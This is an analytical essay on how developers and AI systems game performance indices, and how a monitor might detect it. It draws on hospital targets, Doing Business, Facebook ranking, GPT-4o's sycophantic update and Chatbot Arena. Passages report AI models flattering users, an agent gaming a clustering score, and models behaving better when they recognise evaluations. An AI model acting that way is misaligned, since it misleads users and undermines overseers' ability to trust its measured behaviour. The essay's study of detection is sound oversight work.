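*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete goal for long enough always ends badly. The paper considers an AI system whose designer specified only part of what people want, but the theorem could also apply to a developer pursuing an index. Its main assumptions are as follows.

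- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The goal, or "proxy", counts some of the attributes but not all.
- The optimiser keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow.
- Among the outcomes that resources allow, those at least as good as any chosen level lie within fixed bounds. This is the case, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses, under some further conditions.

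The theorem says that well-being will then fall below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

To see why, consider every possible outcome with at least today's level of well-being. Because these outcomes lie within fixed bounds, one of them has the highest proxy score. The optimiser can beat that score by taking a little from an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to raise one it measures. The new outcome scores higher than every outcome with at least today's level of well-being, so its level of well-being must be lower than today's. An optimiser that keeps raising the score will end up with outcomes like this.

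Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero, the feed would develop like this:

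| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and community well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 each | 6.4 each | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 each | 5.0 each | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide only up to the middle row, so updating it can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people regularly choose new attributes for the proxy, picking those that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and engagement, because they are scarce. As long as people review the choice before conditions have changed too much, every rise in the proxy is a real improvement. This guarantee requires an optimiser that doesn't waste resources. If the optimiser might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain in the proxy, the only safe response is to switch it off at once. Another solution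 is to keep all omitted attributes constant, but that requires knowing what they are.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fit a developer. Every dashboard is incomplete, engineers' hours and users' attention are limited, and losing one's friends or livelihood can be very bad. However, no developer pursues a well-being index alone or without limit. It also wants revenue and a good reputation, and users can leave, although their leaving does little to protect a translator who was never a customer. Some improvements, such as fixing a bug, can be made without making anything else worse. We can therefore use the theorem to predict the direction of the pressure, but not how far things will go. The guarantee for updating may not hold either, since a monitor might review its weights only every two years while companies release new models every few months.

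The theorem is too optimistic in assuming that the proxy correctly measures the attributes it includes. It therefore covers an optimiser that neglects the omitted attributes, but not one that also fakes the measurements of the included ones.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose the developer in the invented example has ten units of effort to spend, perhaps ten months of a team's work. The monitor publishes the average weights of the affected people.

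| | Free time | Skills | Social connection | Income security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rise in measured score per unit of effort | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Rise in index per unit of effort | 0.0033 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

A unit spent on free time raises the index at least four times as much as a unit spent on anything else, so the developer spends all ten units on free time. This raises the index by 0.033, compared with 0.013 if the developer divided them equally.

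Now suppose each unit spent on free time also lowers social connection by 0.003, because the chatbot answers messages from friends that users would otherwise answer themselves. Connection falls by 0.03, which lowers the index by 0.26 × 0.03 = 0.008. The index still rises by 0.025, so the developer has no reason to change its plan.

Finally, suppose only a fifth of the measured gain in free time is real. The survey might count the time users save on writing but miss the time they spend correcting the chatbot's drafts. The real gain is then 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the true change in value is

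0.33 × 0.02 − 0.26 × 0.03 = −0.001

The developer has made people slightly worse off while raising its published index by 0.025. If it had spent all ten units on skills and the gain had been real, people would have been better off by 0.008, but the index would have risen by only that much. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a team that tries many changes and keeps whichever raises the index most will get the same result.

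### What publishing the weights adds

The best plan depends on the weights. The next table shows how much one unit of effort would raise the index under each group's weights. The figures are in thousandths and include the side effect on social connection.

| Weights | Free time | Skills | Social connection | Income security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Workers' | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
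| Others' | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The developer puts all ten units into free time under users' weights or the average, into income security under workers' weights, and into social connection under the others' weights. If the weights are published, the developer knows which of these plans to follow. It also knows how much harm it can do without lowering the index, since under the average weights each gain of 0.010 in free time offsets a loss of nearly 0.013 in social connection.

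Keeping the weights uncertain might therefore help. Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know which exam topics will come up have to study all of them. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a version in which the employer chooses at random between two sets of weights after the worker has acted. Suppose a coin toss decides between users' and workers' weights. Spending everything on free time would raise the index by 0.044 or 0.004, depending on the toss. A developer that mainly wanted to avoid a bad result would instead spend 1.7 units on free time and 8.3 on income security, which would raise the index by 0.009 either way.

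But a developer that cared only about the average result would still choose free time. Ederer and colleagues find that random weights are worse than published ones if the worker is not cautious enough to spread effort across both tasks or doesn't privately know which task is easier, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort. A large company with many products may not be cautious about the score of one of them.

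The weights would also be hard to keep secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, note that people can learn about a secret rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. A developer could also estimate the weights by running its own survey of what people value. Secret weights would defeat much of the purpose of a citizen-weighted index, because people couldn't check that the monitor had used their answers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the same conflict for AI systems in general, where disclosing metrics may make them easier to game, but outsiders can't fully understand how a system works without them.

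### Multiplying the scores

A developer has more reason to raise the lowest score in an index that multiplies its parts, because low scores count for more. Suppose free time and social connection have equal weights and both start at 0.20, and a developer has ten units of effort, each of which raises free time by 0.04 or connection by 0.03. If the index adds the scores, the developer raises it most by putting all ten units into free time. If it multiplies them, the best split is 5.8 units for free time and 4.2 for connection.

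In the main example, multiplying the scores doesn't help because free time, which starts with the lowest score and is also the easiest to raise, still gets all ten units. Multiplying also gives developers the most reward for faking the lowest score. If social connection has a weight of 0.26, raising its score from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the index by 20%, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 adds only 3.5%.

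Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can get people to divide their effort as intended if any formula that never penalises a higher score can. But the weights in that sum may have to differ from the ones citizens gave, so a monitor might have to choose between expressing citizens' priorities and giving developers the right incentives.

### Why more indicators help only up to a point

Using several indicators of the same dimension can make an index reward real improvement more than tricks, because a real improvement tends to raise all of them. Suppose the monitor measures skills with a quiz in the app and with a separate test that people take without help. A unit of effort spent on teaching users raises both scores by 0.004. A unit spent on hints for the quiz raises the quiz score by 0.006 and leaves the test score unchanged. Hints raise the overall score more if only the quiz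 counts, but if both count equally, teaching raises the average by 0.004 and hints raise it by only 0.003.

This stops working if the tricks are too effective. Suppose the developer can raise either score by 0.009 per unit with a trick made for that test. Putting half a unit into each trick then raises both scores by 0.0045, more than teaching does. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that in such cases no choice of weights makes teaching the best plan.

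Extra indicators can also serve as checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on supervising AI assistants, calculates how often false reports of success can be rewarded if failing any check means no reward. With K independent checks that each catch a share s of false reports, at most (1 − s)^K of them get through. If each check catches half, one check lets through up to 50% and four let through up to about 6%. More checks reduce the share, but it reaches zero only if one of them is perfect. Four questions in the same survey would not be four independent checks, because a developer that put users in a good mood beforehand could influence all the answers at once.

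More indicators may also expose conflicts that better measurement can't resolve. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to sort items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised the coherence score by making the groups so small that many contained a single item, which made the result useless. The researchers restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but the agent still never met all three criteria at once in 15 runs. They attribute this to a real conflict between the criteria.

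A badly chosen extra indicator can make things worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal but must first pass through an intermediate step. If the step earns a twentieth of that reward, the agent gets the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a monitor that gave credit for introducing users to possible friends might lead to many introductions but few friendships. This supports the UN expert group's decision to include only outcomes.

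### When pursuing the index does good

A developer that concentrates on free time isn't necessarily gaming the index. If the whole measured gain were real and nobody lost contact with friends, putting ten units into free time would be worth 0.033 by people's own weights, more than any other plan. Getting developers to do what people value is one of the main reasons to have a monitor.

Even with the side effect on friendships, the plan leaves people better off if more than about 24% of the measured gain in free time is real. If more than about 48% is real, it is also better than spending all ten units on skills. Above that second threshold, the developer's interest and the public's coincide, even though the indicator is still far from perfect. Improving the free-time indicator until it passed that threshold would be more useful than trying to stop developers from pursuing it.

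Repeated measurement may also favour real improvements over gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements last into later rounds but gaming must be repeated each round, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. In the invented example, a unit of effort spent on a trick that raised free time for a single year would add 0.0033 to the index. The same effort spent on a lasting improvement in skills would add 0.0008 every year, or 0.0040 over five years. But a developer that expects to replace its product next year has little reason to wait five years.

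The amount of gaming should also depend on the stakes. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* summarises a study that found teachers cheating on tests in 3% to 5% of elementary classrooms, and found that relatively small changes in incentives affected the amount of cheating. Suppose a unit of effort costs the developer $100,000. Effort spent on improving free time, with its side effect, pays only if a rise of 0.01 in the index is worth at least about $400,000 in contracts and reputation. Below that amount, the developer ignores the index, so readers get figures that nobody has tried to distort.

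Low stakes also give the developer no reason to improve anything. Working on skills is profitable only if a 0.01 rise in the score is worth at least $1.25 million, while the misleading plan becomes profitable at much lower stakes. A monitor that only informs the public might keep the stakes too low for the misleading plan to be profitable, but it can't guarantee this, because customers and journalists decide how much a score matters.

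## What happened when other indicators began to carry rewards?

Governments and companies have often tied jobs, money or publicity to an indicator, and some of the results are well documented. Sometimes the people being measured distorted the figures, sometimes the publisher did, and in one case a company misled itself.

### Hospital waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005, the British government rated England's hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from zero to three stars each year. Waiting times were among the most important measures in this policy, which became known as "targets and terror". Trusts with three stars gained more independence, while managers of trusts with none risked dismissal. Twelve trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

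Reported waiting times improved. According to Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department in 2002, compared with 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such ratings, and found that long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. At least some of the improvement was therefore probably real, although hospitals supplied the figures.

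Some of those figures were false. Bevan and Hood cite a 2001 audit that found nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three and errors at 19. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

Other hospitals reported accurate figures but met their targets in ways that didn't help patients. Some kept ambulances waiting outside, because the four hours began only when a patient entered the building. In 2003, the government judged emergency departments on a single week in March, so many hospitals brought in extra staff for that week. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients are thought to have lost some of their sight over two years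 as a result. An audit of the hospital's waiting times would have found nothing wrong, since its doctors did see new patients sooner.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the improvement was genuine, because the government had no systematic way of checking the data. The star ratings ended in 2005, but many of the waiting-time targets remained.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

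For 17 years, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. By 2019, it covered 190 countries and 41 indicators. People in each country answered questionnaires, and a team of about 60 turned their answers into scores. Governments wanted a high rank to attract investors and show that their reforms worked. The Bank also had a stake in the rankings, because it relied on governments for capital and sold some of them advice on reform.

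By October 2017, the team had finished the next edition. China had dropped from 78th to 85th because countries near it in the ranking had improved more. The Bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers whom the Bank hired to investigate, describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

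Senior officials asked the team to try several ways of raising China's rank. Adding data from Hong Kong, which ranked 5th on its own, would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would also have raised China's rank, but the same rule would have raised other countries. The team's leaders then looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage elsewhere. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which returned the country to 78th place.

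The index used about 490,000 data points a year, or roughly 2,600 per country, and changing about three of China's moved it seven places. Using the same formula for every country had helped to block one kind of manipulation, but it did not protect against changes to a single country's data.

In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of countries that had improved most. Staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan, then adjusted the United Arab Emirates' data to match because the two countries had similar tax systems. They also left out three of Azerbaijan's reforms, lowering its score by nearly two points. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then supervised it, introduced a new scoring method weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He told the investigators that the method was more accurate, but conceded that he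 may have been wrong to skip the usual consultation.

Staff exposed the manipulation. In an internal audit described in the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), nine of the 15 team members interviewed reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Those eight kept quiet for fear of retaliation until June 2020, when they reported the problem to their managers, more than two and a half years after the first false ranking appeared. Five of the nine irregular changes had passed all three required levels of review. Such review can catch careless errors, but it does little to stop changes that the reviewers' own superiors want.

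The World Bank (2020) published the audits and corrected the data for the four affected countries. In September 2021, after receiving the investigators' report, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the index. The investigators, Machen and colleagues, had concluded that pressure to help China came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Georgieva, though they found no proof that Kim ordered any improper change. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in office.

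The World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with *Business Ready*, whose first edition, in 2024, had no overall ranking. This removes the result that governments would be most tempted to target, although a government may still care about its score on a single topic.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted to improve users' well-being by showing them more from friends and family, even if they spent less time on the site. Internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* show that the company was also worried that people were commenting and sharing less.

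Facebook scored posts by their interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes and no comments earned 100 points, while one with 20 likes and ten substantial comments earned 320, even if the commenters were arguing.

The reward was a larger audience. The formula was secret, but publishers and political parties could see which posts spread. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party had shifted from an equal mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the change. They also found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

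According to the newspaper, staff proposed weakening the boost for posts that the system predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepted this for political and health content, but was reluctant to go further if that would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. By then the company was protecting the measure even where its own researchers doubted that it served users. In 2020 Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The *Washington Post*, which also saw internal documents, reported that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

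Facebook replied, correctly, that political division was much older than its ranking system. The documents show that some publishers and parties adapted to the formula, but not how much angrier it made the public.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, though nobody had set out to game an indicator. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

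OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company rates a model's answers using several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers. The weighted signals work much like a composite index, except that the model is trained directly to raise its score. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

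A made-up example shows how a new indicator can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. In a weighted average, the honest answer scores higher as long as users' ratings have less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

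The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and relied on the favourable results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the flattery clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since promised to test for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

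In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this explanation, since the harm it found appeared over weeks. Designers of a citizen-weighted dashboard could make the same mistake if they measured whether users approved of a chatbot's answers instead of how users' lives were going.

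### Testing many models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores, which work roughly like chess ratings:

A's expected share of votes against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 17 points, for example, means winning about 52.4% of votes. A high place brings a developer publicity and can attract customers.

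*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

To show that luck alone could raise a model's score, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Developers that entered more models received more of the public's questions. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. In another experiment, training a model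 largely on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not conflict. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that AI, not people, judged the test on which the win rate doubled. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

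New votes correct for luck, as the website says, but not for a model tailored to voters' tastes, because the new voters share those tastes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to the public. The entered version ranked second, while the public one later entered at around 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the website said Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports the website's view that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" is a good thing. This view is unconvincing because people sometimes prefer what isn't good for them, as with the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in the same month.

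### How the leaderboard has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By April 2026, Arena had clearly adopted one of them, according to the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers receive private scores and may withdraw a version |
| Set a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several allowed, with no published number |
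| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Arena has also made changes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model privately, until enough people have voted on the released version. That month it also began removing votes from people who voted in statistically abnormal ways. Arena now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. Developers that offer a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they release. This rule addresses what Meta did, but developers can still test many versions and publish the one that scores best.

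In autumn 2026, Arena corrected two measures that rewarded models for making mistakes. One, steerability, recorded whether a model fixed an error after the user pointed it out. A model that made ten errors and fixed eight scored 80%, while a model that made two and fixed one scored 50%, although it made far fewer errors and left fewer uncorrected. Arena now judges every answer it can, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. A well-being dashboard could have the same flaw. If it counted how many lonely users felt better after a conversation, a chatbot that first made more users lonely could score higher.

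Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue from this service has reached a yearly rate of $100 million. This creates a conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that Arena favours its customers. Machen and colleagues found that most of the World Bank employees they spoke to worried about a similar conflict, because the Bank sold advice to countries while ranking them.

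### Have governments gamed well-being dashboards?

Neither Britain's well-being dashboard nor the Better Life Index has had a scandal like the one over *Doing Business*, perhaps partly because of their design. Much of the data comes from surveys of randomly chosen people, whose answers a minister can hardly influence, and Britain's dashboard has no overall score to push up.

However, officials have little to gain from manipulating well-being figures. Ministers don't lose their jobs because loneliness has risen by a percentage point. A government that dislikes a dashboard can also stop publishing it, which is less risky than falsifying it. In 2026, New Zealand's government ended the legal duty to report on well-being, though it gave other reasons.

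Similar statistics that did have consequences can help separate the two explanations. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced staff responsible for the consumer price index at the national statistics office. Official inflation then stayed near 10% for years, while independent estimates were often above 20%. The lower official figure saved the government money, because payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation. It also reduced the number of people counted as poor, because the poverty line depended on official prices. The official poverty rate fell to 4.7% in early 2013, when researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina put it above 25%.

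Economists exposed the gap between Argentina's official and actual inflation by collecting prices themselves, partly from supermarket websites. The government fined several firms for publishing their own estimates, and in 2013 the IMF censured Argentina. After a change of government, the statistics office rebuilt its methods and reported a poverty rate of 32.2% in 2016.

Argentina's statistics office had professional staff and established methods, as the producers of well-being dashboards do today, but these didn't protect its figures once money and votes depended on them. Well-being dashboards probably have a clean record more because their results have lacked consequences than because they are well designed. That record would offer little reassurance if a city tied a contract to a dashboard's results.

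### What a monitor of AI systems would share with these cases

| Case | Who supplied the data | Was the formula public? | Main reward | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital targets | The hospitals | Yes | Managers' jobs and independence | Auditors and inspectors |
| *Doing Business* | Local respondents, scored by Bank staff | Yes | Investment and prestige for countries, capital for the Bank | Staff |
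| Facebook | Users, through their clicks | No | A larger audience | Internal researchers, then a whistleblower |
| GPT-4o | Users, through their ratings | No | Higher ratings in training, and approval for release | Users and staff |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters, on models that developers chose to enter | Yes | Publicity | Outside researchers |
| Argentina | The statistics office | Yes | Lower bond payments and better headlines | Independent economists |

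Neither secrecy, as Facebook found, nor openness prevented gaming, but openness made gaming easier to expose. Singh and colleagues could study the leaderboard partly because its operators had released data on past votes, whereas outsiders learned the details of Facebook's formula only from leaked documents more than three years after it took effect.

The size of the reward mattered less than one might expect. Hospital managers feared losing their jobs, but a developer entered 27 models for little more than a higher ranking on a website. In all these cases the figures were easy to change, because postponing a follow-up appointment, reclassifying a law or entering another version of a model takes far less effort than curing patients, reforming an economy or building a better model.

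A monitor that surveys randomly chosen people, including non-users, would have some protection that the hospital targets lacked, because the AI developer can't alter their answers afterwards. But the developer still controls the product and holds the usage records. It could time its efforts to the survey, as the hospitals did in March 2003, or neglect whatever the survey leaves out, as Bristol Eye Hospital did.

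Small manipulations would be worthwhile when scores are close, as in the invented example, where the index fell by only 0.001. *Doing Business* had the same weakness. A rise of less than one point in China's score moved it up seven places in the ranking.

Some kinds of harm may also take longer to discover than others. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days because flattery is visible in a single conversation. False figures on social connection might go unnoticed for as long as China's ranking did, because no single conversation shows a friendship fading.

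The monitor's own interests may be the greatest danger. A government that runs a monitor may also want AI companies to invest in the country, and a private monitor may depend on their fees. Machen and colleagues recommended regular outside audits of *Doing Business*, protection for staff who report pressure, and keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final. An AI monitor could easily copy that last measure. If the Bank's leaders had first seen China's rank on publication day, they could not have asked anyone to change it beforehand.

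## How would gaming show in the data, and can it be told from real improvement?

The people who run a monitor will rarely catch a developer gaming the scores, so when a score rises they will have to work out whether anyone's life has improved. Most forms of gaming leave a pattern in the data, but honest behaviour can leave a very similar one. Each pattern therefore needs a test that gives different results for gaming and honest behaviour.

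| Form of gaming | Pattern | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on public test items | High scores on published questions, lower ones on new questions | The new questions are harder | Measure the same gap on questions nobody has published |
| Behaving differently when tested | Fewer harmful replies in tests than in ordinary use | Test conversations are unlike ordinary ones | Replay real conversations and compare with rates after release |
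| Shedding vulnerable users | The average rises as low scorers leave | They left because they had recovered | Follow everyone who was a user at the start |
| Timing surveys or choosing recipients | Good results in survey weeks or among those invited | Holidays, or happier people answering more readily | Draw names and dates at random |
| Moving harm elsewhere | Measured dimensions rise while complaints about others grow | A recession or another outside cause | Randomise the feature and measure more dimensions and groups |
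| Clustering above a threshold | Many results barely pass and few barely fail | Developers improved their products until they passed | Check the products that barely passed on a held-out indicator |
| Recruiting respondents | Users' share of answers jumps and the weights shift | More people now use the product | Compare with a random sample of affected people |
| Lobbying over definitions | A score jumps when a definition changes | The old definition was out of date | Apply both definitions to the same data |
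| Withholding data | Gaps and delays where results are probably poor | Privacy rules, small groups or technical faults | Survey the missing group independently |

### Behaviour tests

Behaviour tests are easy to game because a developer can train a model on the published questions. This can also happen by accident when the questions circulate online.

To measure the effect, Opoku and Banahene (2026, *CleanScore*) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 school maths problems. Accuracy on those problems rose by 25 percentage points relative to problems left out of the training, but it also rose by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. An auditor who compared the original questions with rewordings would therefore notice only 6 of the 25 points and miss about 76% of the effect, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 50% to 113%).

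A gap between old and new questions doesn't prove gaming by itself either. Opoku and Banahene cite a study in which models with no known exposure to a test still did about 21 points better on the original questions than on paraphrases, presumably because the paraphrases were harder or less natural. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that a model may also do best on familiar questions simply because they are easier, since easy questions tend to be short and formulaic and so probably recur online more often.

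Opoku and Banahene check for training on the test by adding unpublished control questions, each with its own rewordings. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on a test's public wording than on its rewordings, but only 4 points higher on the original control questions than on their rewordings. The extra 6-point advantage suggests training on the test, as long as rewording makes both sets harder by about the same amount. They found no such advantage in five openly available models. However, their rule for reporting an advantage is so cautious that it would flag a real 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so a negative result doesn't rule out training on the test.

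Writing new questions is better than rewording old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) did this for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and concluded from twenty models' scores that gaming was occurring. It defines gaming as any process that creates a systematic gap between test scores and practical usefulness, so the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

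A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of the model's reasoning samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists such remarks as a factor in how far its own assessment can be trusted, and reports about as many as in earlier models.

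But a model that does better in tests than in ordinary use hasn't necessarily recognised the tests, since test conversations differ from ordinary ones in many ways. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a more realistic test, in which researchers replay real conversations with a new model and later compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. If a model misbehaved in 1 of 1,000 replays and 3 of 1,000 real conversations, the replays would have been too favourable, whatever the reason. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed this, after removing identifying details. Because the developer holds this data, an outside monitor would need access to a similar collection or to conversations that users had donated.

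Outcome measures largely avoid this problem. Whether someone has friends to confide in doesn't depend on any information the chatbot has about tests, unless the developer or the chatbot can identify which users the monitor is surveying.

### When the unhappiest users leave

A developer can raise its users' average well-being by getting rid of the unhappy ones. It could close the accounts of people who mention self-harm, for example, or remove a feature that lonely people rely on.

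Suppose a chatbot has 900 users who score 0.7 on a well-being scale and 100 distressed users who score 0.2. The average is 0.650. If 60 of the distressed users leave, the average for the remaining 940 rises to 0.679, though nobody is better off. To find out what happened, the monitor has to follow a fixed panel of everyone who was a user at the start, including those who leave.

| What happened to the 60 who left | Average of current users | Average of the original 1,000 |
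|---|---|---|
| They stayed at 0.2 | 0.679 | 0.650 |
| They recovered to 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.680 |
| They fell to 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.644 |

The average of current users is the same in all three cases. In the second, innocent case, the chatbot may have worked so well that people no longer needed it. The panel confirms that improvement, but the published average shows it for the wrong reason.

The panel still works if some answers are missing. If the monitor reaches only 30 of the 60 and finds them still at 0.2, the average of the original 1,000 must lie between 0.644 and 0.674, whatever the other 30 score between 0 and 1. This rules out the published 0.679. If it reaches none of them, the range is 0.638 to 0.698, which is compatible with all three cases. Former users are the hardest people to reach and the most important for this test, so the monitor should collect contact details at the start, independently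 of the app, and pay former users at least as much as current users to answer.

### Who answers, and when

A developer that controls a survey can send it right after a pleasant conversation, or in a week when the app has been urging people to phone their friends. Suppose social connection scores 0.70 in the survey week and 0.64 in each of the other 51 weeks. The developer publishes 0.70, while the average for the year is 0.641.

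Christmas could produce the same rise, so in the same week the monitor should also survey similar people who don't use the product. If their score also rises by 0.06, the season explains the result. A better solution is for the monitor to draw the names itself and survey each person on a random date instead of surveying everyone in one week. With 2,000 people spread over a year, about 38 would answer each week. To influence them, a developer would have to keep encouraging people to see their friends all year, which would be a real improvement.

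A developer could game the survey by choosing who receives it. This is easier to detect from the invitations than from the answers, because happy users may answer more readily even when the invitations are random. If the developer invited users at random, those invited should match all users in age, length of use and number of complaints, apart from chance differences.

A developer can similarly game the surveys that set the weights, by submitting AI-written answers or by using its app to recruit real people who share its priorities. In the invented example, the index rises instead of falling once the app's users make up more than about 52% of respondents.

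Users' share would also grow if more people had started using the chatbot, and a random sample of the population can show whether they have. If they haven't, scaling each group back to its true share removes the developer's gain only if the recruits want the same things as other users. People who respond to an appeal from the app are probably unusually fond of it, so it would be safer not to accept volunteers.

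### Harm that moves out of view

Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by postponing appointments that nobody counted. A chatbot's developer could similarly reduce users' loneliness by having the chatbot talk to them all evening, leaving them less time with their partners, or give them more free time by having it make their decisions for them. The measured scores would then improve while unmeasured harms grew.

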